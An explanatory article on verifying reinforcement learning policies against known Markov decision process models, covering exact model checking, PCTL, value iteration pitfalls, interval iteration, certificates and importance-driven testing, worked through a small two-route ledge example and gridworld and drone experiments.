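# What testing a policy against a known model proves, and how probabilistic and worst-case verification differ

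## Models, policies and properties

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state of a process, such as which way to step on a grid or when to brake. Developers usually test a policy in a simulator before anyone relies on it. Most simulators only approximate what they simulate, but some have exact, published rules. In one well-known toy problem, a player crosses a frozen lake, which is a grid of 16 squares with four holes. *Frozen Lake*, Gymnasium's documentation for the simulator, gives every probability. By default, the player moves in the chosen direction one time in three and slides to each side one time in three. An episode ends when the player falls into a hole, reaches the goal or has made 100 moves.

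Suppose a policy passes every test it is given in a simulator like this, where every rule is public. What does that prove?

What a test proves about a policy depends on what the tester looked at. A tester who asked for the policy's decision in every state can calculate from those decisions and the published probabilities exactly how often the policy fails in the simulator. A tester who only watched runs can't, because even if every run succeeded, the policy may have a failure too rare to have appeared yet. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) argues for formal verification because empirical validation alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. In both cases, the result is about the simulator and applies to a real lake only as far as the simulator's rules hold there.

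The exact calculation is called probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. The user writes down a model of the system and a requirement, and an algorithm checks the model against the requirement. Statistical model checking, developed later, estimates the answer from simulated runs and gives a statistical guarantee of its accuracy. Worst-case verification instead aims to prove that a claim holds for every case in a stated set, such as every run, every move by an opponent or every starting point.

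### Decision processes, policies and chains

The model is a finite Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, defines an MDP as a finite set of states, one of them initial, a finite set of actions, and a function P. For a state s and an action a available in s, P(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. Labels such as "goal" mark the states that matter to a requirement.

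The next state depends only on the current state and action. If the history matters, as with a brake that wears out, the modeller has to include it in the state. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) allows a probability distribution over initial states instead of a single one. This makes little difference because, as *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) points out, one can always add a new initial state with an action that leads to the old ones.

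A decision process includes both random events and choices. Volk and colleagues use a children's board game, First Orchard, in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The die roll is random, but when it shows a basket, the player may take any fruit, and the model assigns no probability to that choice. The full game has about 22,500 states, and in most of them only one action is available.

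A policy chooses an action wherever the model leaves the choice open. The most general policies can depend on the whole history and choose at random. The simplest kind, deterministic and memoryless, is a fixed function σ from states to actions, and "policy" means this kind unless otherwise stated. Even if a large neural network computes the function, it can be checked as a table with one action per state. On the 16-square lake, 11 squares are neither hole nor goal, so only 11 entries in the table matter.

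Many learned policies choose actions at random. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes them deterministic by always taking the action to which the network assigns the highest probability. This is convenient, but any result then applies to the converted policy, not to a deployed system that still chooses actions at random.

Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains. What is left is a Markov chain: a set of states with one probability distribution over next states for each. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) writes this induced chain in one line:

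P^σ(s) = P(s, σ(s))

In each state, look up the policy's action and keep that action's distribution. The chain has the same states as the decision process. (For a policy with memory this fails, and the states of the chain are whole histories.)

A value computed on the induced chain applies to one policy, whereas a value computed on the decision process is the best or worst that any policy could achieve. The two can differ widely. Volk and colleagues took the policy that is best at winning First Orchard and computed a 0.77 probability that it collects all the cherries before the raven arrives. The maximum over all policies is 0.91.

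### The two-route example

A much smaller process, with four states, can illustrate most of what can go right and wrong in such a check. The states are A (the start), B (a ledge), G (the goal) and F (a fall).

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | long | G with probability 0.9, A with 0.1 |
| A (start) | short | B with certainty |
| B (ledge) | step | G with 0.98, F with 0.01, B with 0.01 |
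| B (ledge) | rush | G with 0.9, F with 0.1 |
| G (goal) | none | final |
| F (fall) | none | final |

A run that enters G or F stays there. Model checkers usually represent this with a loop, a single action that leads back to the same state with probability 1. The action names are only labels. The model measures steps, not distance, and "long" finishes in fewer steps on average.

The policy under test takes short in A and step in B. Its induced chain goes from A to B with certainty, and from B to G with probability 0.98, to F with 0.01 and back to B with 0.01. The chain omits the actions long and rush because the policy never takes them.

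The requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.02 from A. The failure probability is the probability, in the model, of ever reaching a failure state from a given start, and F is the only failure state here. The term "failure probability" comes from reliability engineering. *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (2023) notes that insurers call the same quantity the probability of ruin. The 0.02 threshold is set outside the model, in industry perhaps by a technical standard. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure for safety-critical systems.

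### Properties, with and without a step limit

A property is a true-or-false statement about how the process unfolds. The simplest safety property is that no run of the policy reaches a failure state. The policy under test violates it because the action *step* can lead to F. A policy that takes the action *long* in A satisfies it because *long* leads from A only to G or back to A.

One may also require the policy to reach a goal. Reaching it with probability 1 is a weaker requirement than reaching it on every run. Under long, the probability of having reached G is 0.9 after one step and 0.99 after two, and it tends to 1. But the model contains a run that stays in A forever. That run has probability zero, so the policy reaches G with probability 1 but not on every run. For avoiding failure in a finite process, the two requirements are equivalent. If any run reaches F, it does so in finitely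 many steps, each with positive probability, so the probability of failure is above zero.

The third kind of property, the kind used in the requirement above, allows some runs to fail but sets a threshold on their total probability.

Each of these has a version with a step limit, which can change the answer. The policy under test cannot fall within one step, because it spends that step getting from A to B. Within two steps it falls with probability 0.01. With no limit the probability is slightly higher, because a walker who stays on the ledge has to step again (a short equation gives the exact value). A step limit can lower a failure probability but never raise it, so a bound for 100 steps is a weaker result than the same bound with no limit. In the frozen lake, the simulator ends every episode after 100 moves. If a policy stays on safe ice until then, it has not fallen in, but the simulator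 cannot show what it would have done on move 101.

All of these properties concern whole runs. Much of the verification literature addresses the narrower question of whether a policy chooses an unsafe action in a given state, regardless of what happens afterwards. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. "Never rush on the ledge" is such a requirement, and the policy under test meets it, but that alone doesn't show how often the policy falls. According to the survey, a policy can look robust at every step and still violate safety over a long horizon as errors compound.

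### Reading a requirement in PCTL

Model checkers take requirements in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A common choice for Markov chains and decision processes is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. In the notation of PRISM, one of the standard model checkers, the requirement on the two-route policy looks like this:

`P<=0.02 [ F "fall" ]`

The line is easiest to read from the inside out. "fall" is a label that is true only in the state F. The F in front of it is an operator meaning "eventually", not the name of the state, so `F "fall"` means "a fall happens at some point". PRISM's *The P operator*, the manual page for this notation, calls this a path property, which is true or false of a single path through the model. The P and its bound then say something about a state: the paths from that state on which a fall happens have a total probability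 of at most 0.02. The whole line reads "the probability of eventually reaching a fall is at most 0.02".

The requirement is therefore true or false of A, not of any single run, which either ends in a fall or doesn't.

Small changes give the other properties. Replacing `F` with `F<=10` sets a limit of ten steps, and replacing the bound with `P=?` returns the probability itself. The operator G means "always", so `P>=0.98 [ G !"fall" ]` means "with probability at least 0.98, a fall never happens". This is the same requirement, written as a minimum probability of safety instead of a maximum probability of falling. Pranger and colleagues state their safety objectives as minimums, so a reader who compares results should check which form the threshold takes.

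If the model still has open choices, PRISM checks whether the bound holds for all policies. The formula is false in A for the whole two-route process, because a policy that takes short and then rush falls with probability 0.1. This result is not evidence against the policy under test, which never rushes. To check one policy, the user has to apply it first and then check the formula on the induced chain.

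### Three activities called testing

Researchers use "testing" for at least three activities: querying a policy's decisions, observing runs, and checking whether a real system conforms to a model.

Querying a policy means finding out which action it takes in one state, without having to run anything. The method of Pranger and colleagues starts from a decision process, a safety objective and a deterministic policy. It picks states, queries the policy in each, and deletes the actions the policy doesn't take there from the model. The model provides the probabilities throughout, and the tester only has to discover the policy. In the two-route example, two queries, one in A and one in B, reveal the whole policy.

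Observing runs is closer to what most people mean by a test. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a test case as the initial configuration of the environment, which they distinguish from the state the agent takes as input. The tester changes nothing after the agent's first move. The episode then passes or fails according to a rule called an oracle. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) describes this set-up as black-box testing, in which the tester sees the agent and the environment interact for a limited number of steps but has no access to the internals of either.

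In a random environment, the start state alone does not determine whether a policy passes. From A, the policy under test will usually pass and occasionally fall. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* therefore defines a test case as a start state paired with a key that determines all of the simulator's pseudo-random numbers, so the same test always replays the same run. Passing every test then means that the policy passed for those keys. To find failures with less testing, Lin and colleagues favour starts where the task looks hardest, which cut testing effort by more than half compared with random choice. This is a sensible way to look for bugs, but the share of failures among such tests doesn't estimate the failure probability from an ordinary start.

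Conformance testing checks whether a real system agrees with a model of how it ought to behave, rather than taking the model as given. Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015), in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*, run a test case many times and fail the system if the observed frequencies differ from the model's probabilities by more than a statistical test allows. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, measure how much two systems, such as a design model and its implementation, differ in behaviour.

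"Model-based testing" can mean two things. *Tester versus Bug* (2018) uses it for checking whether a black-box system behaves as its specification describes. Pranger and colleagues use it for querying a policy against a model of its environment, which they assume is correct. If a step on a ledge has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending in a fall in the model, conformance testing would check whether that figure holds on the real ledge. Querying the policy or running the simulator can't check this.

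## What solving the model exactly proves about a policy

A tester who knows what a policy does in every state it can reach has nothing left to estimate. The policy settles every choice, the model supplies every probability, and the failure probability follows by calculation. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model is finite, and the tester has all of its transition probabilities.
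2. The tester knows the policy's action in every state that the policy can reach from the start.
3. The property is a precise statement, such as "a fall happens at some point".
4. The arithmetic is right.

It follows that the calculated number is the true probability, in the model, that a run of the policy has the property.

This is a proof because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An estimate from sampled runs can be wrong because of an unlucky sample, even if the tester does everything correctly. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that occasional incorrect results are inherent to sampling. The exact calculation covers every run the model allows, however rare, so its result needs no confidence level.

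The result is still a probability, so it doesn't establish whether the next trip will end in a fall. Any error in the model's numbers also carries over to the result.

### One equation for each state

Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a failure state from state s. In a failure state, x is 1. In a state from which the policy can never reach failure, x is 0. Everywhere else, x is the average of its values in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

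x(s) = Σ P(s, σ(s), s′) · x(s′), summed over next states s′

This gives one linear equation per state. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) explains that the system has a unique solution if a graph search has first identified the states that can never reach the target. The goal G in the two-route example is one of these states. It loops back to itself, so its equation would be x(G) = x(G), which any number satisfies. Setting x(G) to 0 beforehand removes the ambiguity.

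The policy under test takes short in A and step in B, so its equations are:

x(A) = x(B)

x(B) = 0.98 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 + 0.01 · x(B)

If we write x for x(B), the second line becomes x = 0.01 + 0.01x, so 0.99x = 0.01 and x = 1/99, or about 1.01%. No failure can occur on the walk from A to B, so the failure probability from A is also 1/99, and the policy meets the requirement of at most 0.02.

Adding up the probabilities of the runs that end in a fall gives the same number. The walker falls on the first attempt at the ledge with probability 0.01, on the second with probability 0.01 × 0.01, and so on, and the infinite sum 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001 + … equals 1/99. Solving the equation gives that total in one line, so a finite calculation can cover infinitely many runs.

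### One trip or a thousand

The 1/99 probability of falling applies to one trip from A. Over 1,000 independent trips from A, the probability of at least one fall is 1 − (98/99)^1000, or about 0.99996, and the expected number of falls is about ten. At least one fall becomes more likely than not at 69 trips.

A modeller can build the repetition into the process by replacing the loop at G with a step back to A. The equation for the ledge becomes x = 0.98x + 0.01 + 0.01x, which gives x = 1. The probability of ever falling rises from about 1% to 100%, although the policy and the ledge haven't changed. Both results are correct. The formula `P<=0.02 [ F "fall" ]` has no term for trips, so whether "ever" covers one trip or repeated trips depends on where the model ends a run.

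If the operator wants at most a 2% chance of any fall in 1,000 trips, the risk per trip can be only about one in 50,000. The tested policy's risk is 500 times higher. This calculation assumes that trips are independent, which would be false if the ledge crumbled with use.

### Building the chain from a neural network

A tester can find a large neural network's decisions by querying it one state at a time, even though nobody can read them off its weights. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes a method that queries the policy at the initial state, adds to the chain every state that can come next under the policy's output, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability from the finished chain.

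The method only needs to query the policy in states the policy can reach, because what it would do elsewhere doesn't affect the result. The size of the network hardly matters, since the method uses only the network's outputs. Gross and Spieker contrast this with earlier techniques that analyse the network's internals and scale badly as layers and neurons are added.

If the policy picks actions at random, the tester asks for its probabilities instead of a single action. With π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the chain's transition probabilities are another weighted average:

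P(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over actions a

Suppose a policy on the ledge takes step 90% of the time and rush 10% of the time. Its chance of falling on one attempt is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019, and its chance of staying on the ledge is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Its failure probability x satisfies x = 0.019 + 0.009x, so x is about 1.92%, just inside the requirement. A policy that rushes 11% of the time has a failure probability of about 2.01% and does not meet the requirement.

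If a tester made the first of these policies deterministic by always taking its most likely action, they would get 1.01%, understating the risk by almost half. The gap was much wider in a version of the climbing game Crazy Climber, where Gross and Spieker found a collision probability of 0 for the deterministic version of a trained policy and 1 for the policy as it actually behaves. That property had no step limit, so even rare mistakes could make a collision certain over a long enough climb. In two other games, about crossing a road and dodging obstacles, the two methods gave the same result to the reported precision.

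Randomness also makes the chain bigger, because every action with a positive probability can open up more states. In the obstacle game, the deterministic policy produced a chain of 625 states, which took 1.5 seconds to build and check. The randomised policy produced 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions and took 1,325 seconds, nearly all of it to build the chain. The larger state count is consistent with an agent and two obstacles that each have 25 possible positions (25 × 25 × 25). If so, a third obstacle would bring the total to about 390,000 states. This growth is the main limit on the method, which also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

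### When the arithmetic is wrong

Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but for millions, model checkers commonly use value iteration. It starts with a value of 0 in every state except the failure states, then repeatedly applies the equations as updates. After k rounds, each state's value is the probability of failing within k steps. The values rise towards the true answer, and the program stops when a round changes them by less than some threshold.

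The weakness lies in the stopping rule, because a small change doesn't imply a small remaining error. Consider a state that a process leaves only rarely: in each step it fails with probability 10⁻⁷, succeeds with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise stays put. Failure and success are equally likely, so the true failure probability is 0.5. The equation agrees:

x = 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷) · x, so x = 1/2

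Value iteration starts at 0, and its first update gives 10⁻⁷. This change is below the absolute stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, although the true probability is 0.5.

A stricter threshold reduces the error but doesn't solve the problem. In this process, the remaining error is always about five million times the latest change. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the program would run for about 11.5 million rounds and report 0.45. Some tools instead measure the change relative to the current value. With that rule and a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the program would stop at about 0.083.

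Value iteration approaches the failure probability from below, so stopping early makes the policy look safer than it is. A tester can sometimes catch this by also calculating the probability of success. Here the same rule would report 10⁻⁷ for success too, so the two probabilities would add up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 1.

Model checkers relied on stopping rules like this for years. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no stopping rule with a guarantee was known until a few years before its publication, even for the basic problem of reaching a target. In *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), Hartmanns and Kaminski note that the default threshold of 10⁻⁶ has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. On a small example with a true answer of 0.75, Quatmann and Katoen got 0.7248 from both PRISM and Storm at that threshold.

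Standard value iteration converges well on most practical models, but its errors aren't limited to contrived examples. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, reports that on a set of 80 benchmark problems, it gave five wrong results in Storm and seven in mcsta, another model checker. The paper counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1% of the true value.

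One remedy is to solve the equations exactly, using fractions instead of rounded decimals. This gives 1/99 for the two-route policy and 1/2 for the slow process, without a stopping rule. But the fractions can become enormous, which slows the calculation. In the same comparison, an exact form of value iteration solved only 25 of the 80 problems within 15 minutes. A method that improves a policy step by step, solving each induced chain exactly as linear equations, solved 50, and significantly more when it started from a good policy found by ordinary value iteration. The best floating-point methods with a guarantee solved 77.

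### Closing in from both sides

Interval iteration, one of those methods, runs value iteration twice. One copy starts from 0 and approaches the answer from below, while the other starts from 1 and approaches it from above. The true probability always lies between them, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. For the two-route policy, the bounds on the failure probability from A close quickly:

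| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0101 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.010101 | 0.010102 |

The first update changes nothing at A because the effect of the fall has only reached B. After the second update, the upper bound is 0.02, which proves that the requirement is met. The tester could stop there without knowing the exact value.

On the slow process, the first update leaves an interval from 0.0000001 to 0.9999999, which is correct but obviously too wide to be much use. Narrowing it to less than 10⁻⁶ takes about 69 million updates. Slow convergence therefore makes interval iteration take longer, whereas it can make the older rule return an inaccurate result without any warning. On the example where PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, Quatmann and Katoen found that interval iteration gave the right answer in both tools after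 roughly 300,000 iterations.

The upper bounds converge only if the program handles loops first. If it didn't set G's value to 0, the loop there would keep G's upper bound at 1. When the model still has open choices, the program must also handle groups of states in which some policy could circle forever, and this step is a source of bugs. Hartmanns and colleagues found no wrong results from interval iteration in Storm but 12 in mcsta, which they attribute at least partly to mcsta's handling of such groups. So a program can give wrong answers even when the algorithm it implements has been proved correct.

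Rounding is another source of error. A computer's floating-point numbers can't represent 0.01 exactly, and ordinary rounding can push a lower bound above the true value. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Their program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof by machine. The proof extends from the mathematics of decision processes to the low-level code that a compiler turns into a program.

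The theorem states that the two returned numbers enclose the true minimum or maximum probability, however many updates the program has made. (In a Markov chain, which has no open choices, the minimum and maximum are the same.) It doesn't guarantee that the floating-point bounds will meet, though they came within 10⁻⁶ of each other in every test.

On 49 benchmarks with between a million and 100 million states, Kohlen and colleagues found that this verified program ran about as fast as mcsta's unverified versions, although verified programs are often far slower than ordinary ones. It used 20% more memory on average than the C# version, probably because of how C# manages memory and not because of the verification. The proof covers only the iteration. The code that reads the model, simplifies it and converts its probabilities remained unverified, and the guarantee is lost if that code passes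 on a malformed model.

### Certificates that anyone can check

An alternative to verifying the solver is to have it produce a certificate with each result. A certificate is a short proof of that result, which a much simpler program can check, so users don't have to trust the solver. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for the probabilities that model checkers calculate.

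To certify an upper bound on a failure probability, the solver supplies a number for every state, with 1 for each failure state. The checker applies the equations to these numbers once. If no number goes up, each one is an upper bound on the probability of failure from its state.

For the two-route policy, we can start with candidate failure probabilities of 0.02 for A and B, 0 for G and 1 for F. One update leaves A at 0.02 and lowers B to 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0102. No value increased, so the failure probability from A is at most 0.02, which a reader can check by hand.

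The test works because value iteration from 0 starts below the proposed numbers and never rises above them. If one set of values is below another, it stays below after both are updated, and updating the proposed numbers doesn't raise them. The true probabilities are the limit of this iteration, so they can't exceed the proposed numbers either.

The wrong answer for the slow process fails the test. If 10⁻⁷ were an upper bound, an update wouldn't raise it, but one update raises it to almost 2 × 10⁻⁷. With one line of arithmetic, the checker can reject a result that the solver's stopping rule had accepted.

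Proving a lower bound requires an extra condition. If a solver proposed the value 1 for every state of the two-route example, one update would leave all the values unchanged, even though the policy hardly ever falls. The certificate must therefore also show that each state with a positive value has a path to failure, by giving its distance in steps: 0 for F, 1 for B, 2 for A. G has no such path, so its value must be 0, which rules out the solver's proposal.

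Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved their checker correct in Isabelle/HOL. They solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems with at least one of two methods. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as the ordinary calculation with their exact method, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with a version of interval iteration. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models of up to about a million states. Above ten million states, the solver usually ran out of time before producing a certificate. Ordinary interval iteration, which doesn't round carefully, produced many invalid certificates. The checks also exposed bugs in the new code while the team was writing it.

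*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extends the idea to several requirements at once, with certificates for combinations such as reaching a goal often enough while avoiding failure often enough. The method also produces a witness, which helps a developer see why the result holds.

A certificate proves that the arithmetic is correct for the model the checker receives. In the system of Chatterjee and colleagues, unverified code still translates the user's description into that model. When the policy is a neural network, the program that queries it and builds the chain is also unverified. If that program records *step* where the network would choose *rush*, the certificate will be valid, but for a different policy.

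## Proving a policy safe from only some of its decisions

Solving the induced chain requires knowing the policy's action in every state it can reach, but with a known model, a tester can often prove a requirement by querying fewer states. Suppose the tester of the two-route policy has queried only the ledge, B, and learned that the policy takes *step* there. From A, the policy either goes the long way, where it can't fall, or goes to the ledge, where it falls with probability 1/99. Both probabilities are below 0.02, so the policy meets the requirement whichever route it takes, and the tester doesn't need to query A.

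The general method treats every unqueried decision as an unresolved choice, like the player's free pick of fruit in First Orchard. The tester calculates the lowest and highest failure probabilities over all the ways of filling in those choices. The policy passes if the highest is within the limit and fails if the lowest is over it. Otherwise, the tester has to query more states.

### Why the bounds hold

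Let σ be the policy under test, Q the set of states queried so far, and f(τ) the failure probability of a policy τ from the start. Then:

min f(τ) ≤ f(σ) ≤ max f(τ), over all policies τ that agree with σ on Q

This holds because the tester deletes only actions that σ doesn't take, so σ is still among the allowed policies after every answer. Like the exact calculation, the bounds need no confidence level.

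A further query never adds to the set of allowed policies, so the lower bound, which is the minimum failure probability over that set, can't fall, and the upper bound, which is the maximum, can't rise. Once the tester has queried every state, σ is the only policy left and both bounds equal its exact failure probability.

The inequality holds for every set Q, however the tester arrived at it. A tester may therefore study the earlier answers, go after suspected weak spots and stop as soon as the result is favourable, and the proof is as good as if they had fixed the list of queries in advance. (Statistics from random runs don't generally allow this.)

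A model with 100 unqueried states and two actions in each allows 2¹⁰⁰ policies, but the calculation does not have to list them. It uses the same equations as for a single policy, except that in an unqueried state, x(s) is the largest of the averages for the available actions for the upper bound, and the smallest for the lower bound. The earlier warning about value iteration's stopping rule also applies here.

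These bounds also cover policies that use memory or chance in the unqueried states. As Volk and colleagues note, a deterministic policy without memory can reach the maximum probability of ever entering a set of states, so memory and chance can't make the worst case worse. With a step limit, the worst policy may depend on how many steps remain. The standard calculation allows for that, which can make the bounds slightly wider than necessary but still valid.

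Researchers computed bounds with some choices left open before they used such bounds in testing. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, explored only part of a known model and still obtained lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target. They left the unexplored part of the model open, which saved computation. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built COOL-MC, a tool that can bound the performance of "permissive" policies, which leave several actions open in a state.

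### Importance-driven testing, round by round

Pranger and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called importance-driven testing. It judges the policy from every state in the model, not just from one start, and it chooses its queries by how much each decision could matter. Restated in terms of failure instead of safety, each round goes like this:

1. Bounds: calculate the lowest and highest failure probability from each state, over all policies still allowed.
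2. Classification: mark a state as safe if its highest value is within the limit, and as failing if its lowest value is over the limit. Leave the rest undecided.
3. Stopping: stop if the two bounds differ by less than a chosen amount ε in every state, or if the budget for queries has run out.
4. Ranking: work out how much the decision in each state could change the best result still possible.
5. Querying: ask the policy for its action in the m highest-ranked states.
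6. Restriction: delete the actions that the policy didn't take there, and start again.

For the ranking, let low(s) be the lower bound on failure from s. The best result still possible after taking action a in s is an average over the next states:

low(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · low(s′), summed over next states s′

The importance of s is the largest low(s, a) minus the smallest, over the actions available in s.

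In step 2, a state must count as failing only if its best achievable probability of safety is strictly below the threshold. The paper's pseudocode uses this strict inequality, but its prose also counts a state as failing when the two are equal. With a threshold of 1, the rule in the prose would fail every state, including those that are certain to be safe.

### One query on the ledge

The two-route example needs a single query:

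| Queries so far | Failure bounds from A | Failure bounds from B | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.1 | 1/99 to 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| B (*step*) | 0 to 1/99 | 1/99 | 0.010 | 0 |
| B (*step*), A (*short*) | 1/99 | 1/99 | 0 | 0 |

Before any query, the lower bound on the probability of a fall from A is 0 because the policy might take *long*, and the upper bound is 0.1 because it might take *short* and then *rush*. In B, on the ledge, *rush* leads to a fall with probability 0.1 and *step* with probability 1/99, so the importance of B is the difference, about 0.090. In A, the lowest probability of a fall is 0 after *long* and 1/99 after *short*, because the ranking is calculated as if the policy would then choose *step*. The importance of A is therefore about 0.010, and B ranks first.

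The policy returns *step*, so the tester deletes *rush*. The upper bound from A falls to 1/99, which is below 0.02, so the policy meets the requirement even though the tester has not queried it at A. Only someone who wants the exact value from A needs the last row of the table.

If the answer had been *rush*, B would have failed and the bounds from A would have stayed at 0 to 0.1. The importance of A would then have risen to 0.1, because *short* would lead to a ledge where the policy is known to rush. In a larger model, such increases in importance move the queries backwards from each mistake to the states that lead to it. Pranger and colleagues call the edge of the growing region a safety frontier.

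Starting with A would have taken two queries for this policy. But if a policy takes *long*, querying it in A first settles the result from A with one query, whatever the policy does on the ledge. No order of queries is therefore best for every policy. The paper calls its selection of test cases optimal, meaning that it always tests the states most critical for safety. This doesn't guarantee the fewest possible queries.

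### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking uses only the lower bounds, but it can't permanently overlook a state in which only the worst case is still unknown. Suppose every state has an importance of exactly 0. Then updating the lower bounds leaves them unchanged, whichever allowed actions a policy takes. By the certificate test in the previous section, numbers that an update doesn't raise are upper bounds on the failure probability. The lower bounds are therefore also upper bounds for every allowed policy, so they equal the failure probability exactly.

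A decision whose importance is close to 0, but not exactly 0, can still make the difference between certain safety and certain failure. For example, suppose a state has two actions. *Leave* reaches the goal for certain, while *linger* ends in a fall with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns to the same state. The importance of this state is 0.01, because the ranking measures the effect of one *linger* followed by the best possible behaviour. But a memoryless policy that lingers once will linger every time, so it eventually falls with probability 1.

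In their gridworld experiment, Pranger and colleagues did not query states with importance close to 0. Skipping these states saves queries, but it could leave the tester without an answer in a model with a lingering state. It wouldn't produce a wrong answer, because the bounds for that state would still be 0 and 1.

### A slippery grid and a drone

The gridworld has 7 by 7 squares, and the agent can face in four directions, which makes 196 states. Slippery tiles surround some lava. On these tiles, a forward move succeeds one time in three, and otherwise the agent slides to one side. The agent had to avoid the lava with probability 1, which here means on every run. Pranger and colleagues trained two neural networks for 500,000 steps each, one always from the same starting position and the other from random positions.

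For the first network, the algorithm finished after five rounds and 33 queries, which covered about a sixth of the policy's decisions. It found the policy safe from 145 states and failing from 51, with none undecided. For the second network, it needed only one round to find the policy safe from every state where safety was possible.

One of the experiment's two baselines used the same bounds but picked its queries at random. On average over ten repetitions, it had to query almost every state before it finished. The bounds alone therefore saved few queries here, and the savings came mainly from the ranking. The other baseline ignored the model and ran the policy for ten steps from random states, but it found only a few of the failing ones.

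The second test used policies for flying a drone to a goal without hitting a building or leaving the permitted area. The model has 25,517 states, and the limit on the failure probability was 0.05. Other researchers had computed the policies with methods designed to make them safe, and the team tested one at each of five levels of wind noise: 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. At the three lower levels, each policy passed in every state where passing was possible. At 0.75 the algorithm found 15 states from which the policy failed although a safe alternative existed, and at 1.0 it found 775.

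Random runs gave much less clear results. With a budget of 50,000 queries and at most three steps per test, they produced 613 failed tests at noise level 0.75, where the policy was at fault in only 15 states, and 1,120 at 1.0. A failed run may start in a state where no policy could have met the limit, or it may be one of the few failures that the requirement permits. The budget was also nearly twice the number of states, so a tester with the model could have used about half of it to query every state once and get exact results.

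Making few queries may not save time overall. Importance-driven testing took about 270 seconds at a low noise level, compared with 1,793 for the version with random queries, and 2,422 seconds at the highest level, compared with 4,016. But at the low level, both versions spent only about 0.02 seconds on queries and the rest on rebuilding the model and recalculating. When queries are that fast, querying every state and solving one Markov chain would probably be faster than either version.

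Querying the policy less often helps most when each answer takes a lot of computation, for example when a large model has to generate text for it. But computing the bounds requires building the part of the model that any allowed policy could reach, whereas the exact method of Gross and Spieker builds only the part that the actual policy reaches.

Pranger and colleagues also adapted the algorithm from safety to expected reward. They modelled part of Barcelona as a grid with 426 states, in which an agent must drive to the Sagrada Família within 100 steps and obey the one-way streets. Nine rounds were enough to prove one policy optimal from every state. Another policy made wrong decisions at several crossings. Most of the highest-ranked states were crossings, because the choice of road there determines the route's length.

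### Bad decisions and hopeless positions

The 15 and 775 drone states exclude those from which no policy could have met the limit. The first round of bounds, computed before any query, identifies these excluded states. Each state's lower bound in that round is the best that any policy could achieve from there, so if it is already over the limit, every policy would fail. A state that fails only later would have passed under a better policy. The 51 failing states in the gridworld include both kinds, since the lava squares themselves are counted.

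Even an avoidable failure doesn't show which decision was wrong. One bad decision can cause failure from every state that leads to it, so 775 failing states may come from fewer than 775 bad decisions. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, define a fault as a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some policy is certain to avoid failure from there. Their models have no probabilities, only a set of possible outcomes for each action.

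By that definition, the tested two-route policy's mistake is taking *short* in A, even though the fall happens on the ledge. The ledge is unsafe because both of its actions can end in a fall, while A is safe because *long* is available there. Under the 0.02 limit, the same policy makes no mistake anywhere, so whether a decision counts as an error depends on the requirement as well as on the policy and the model.

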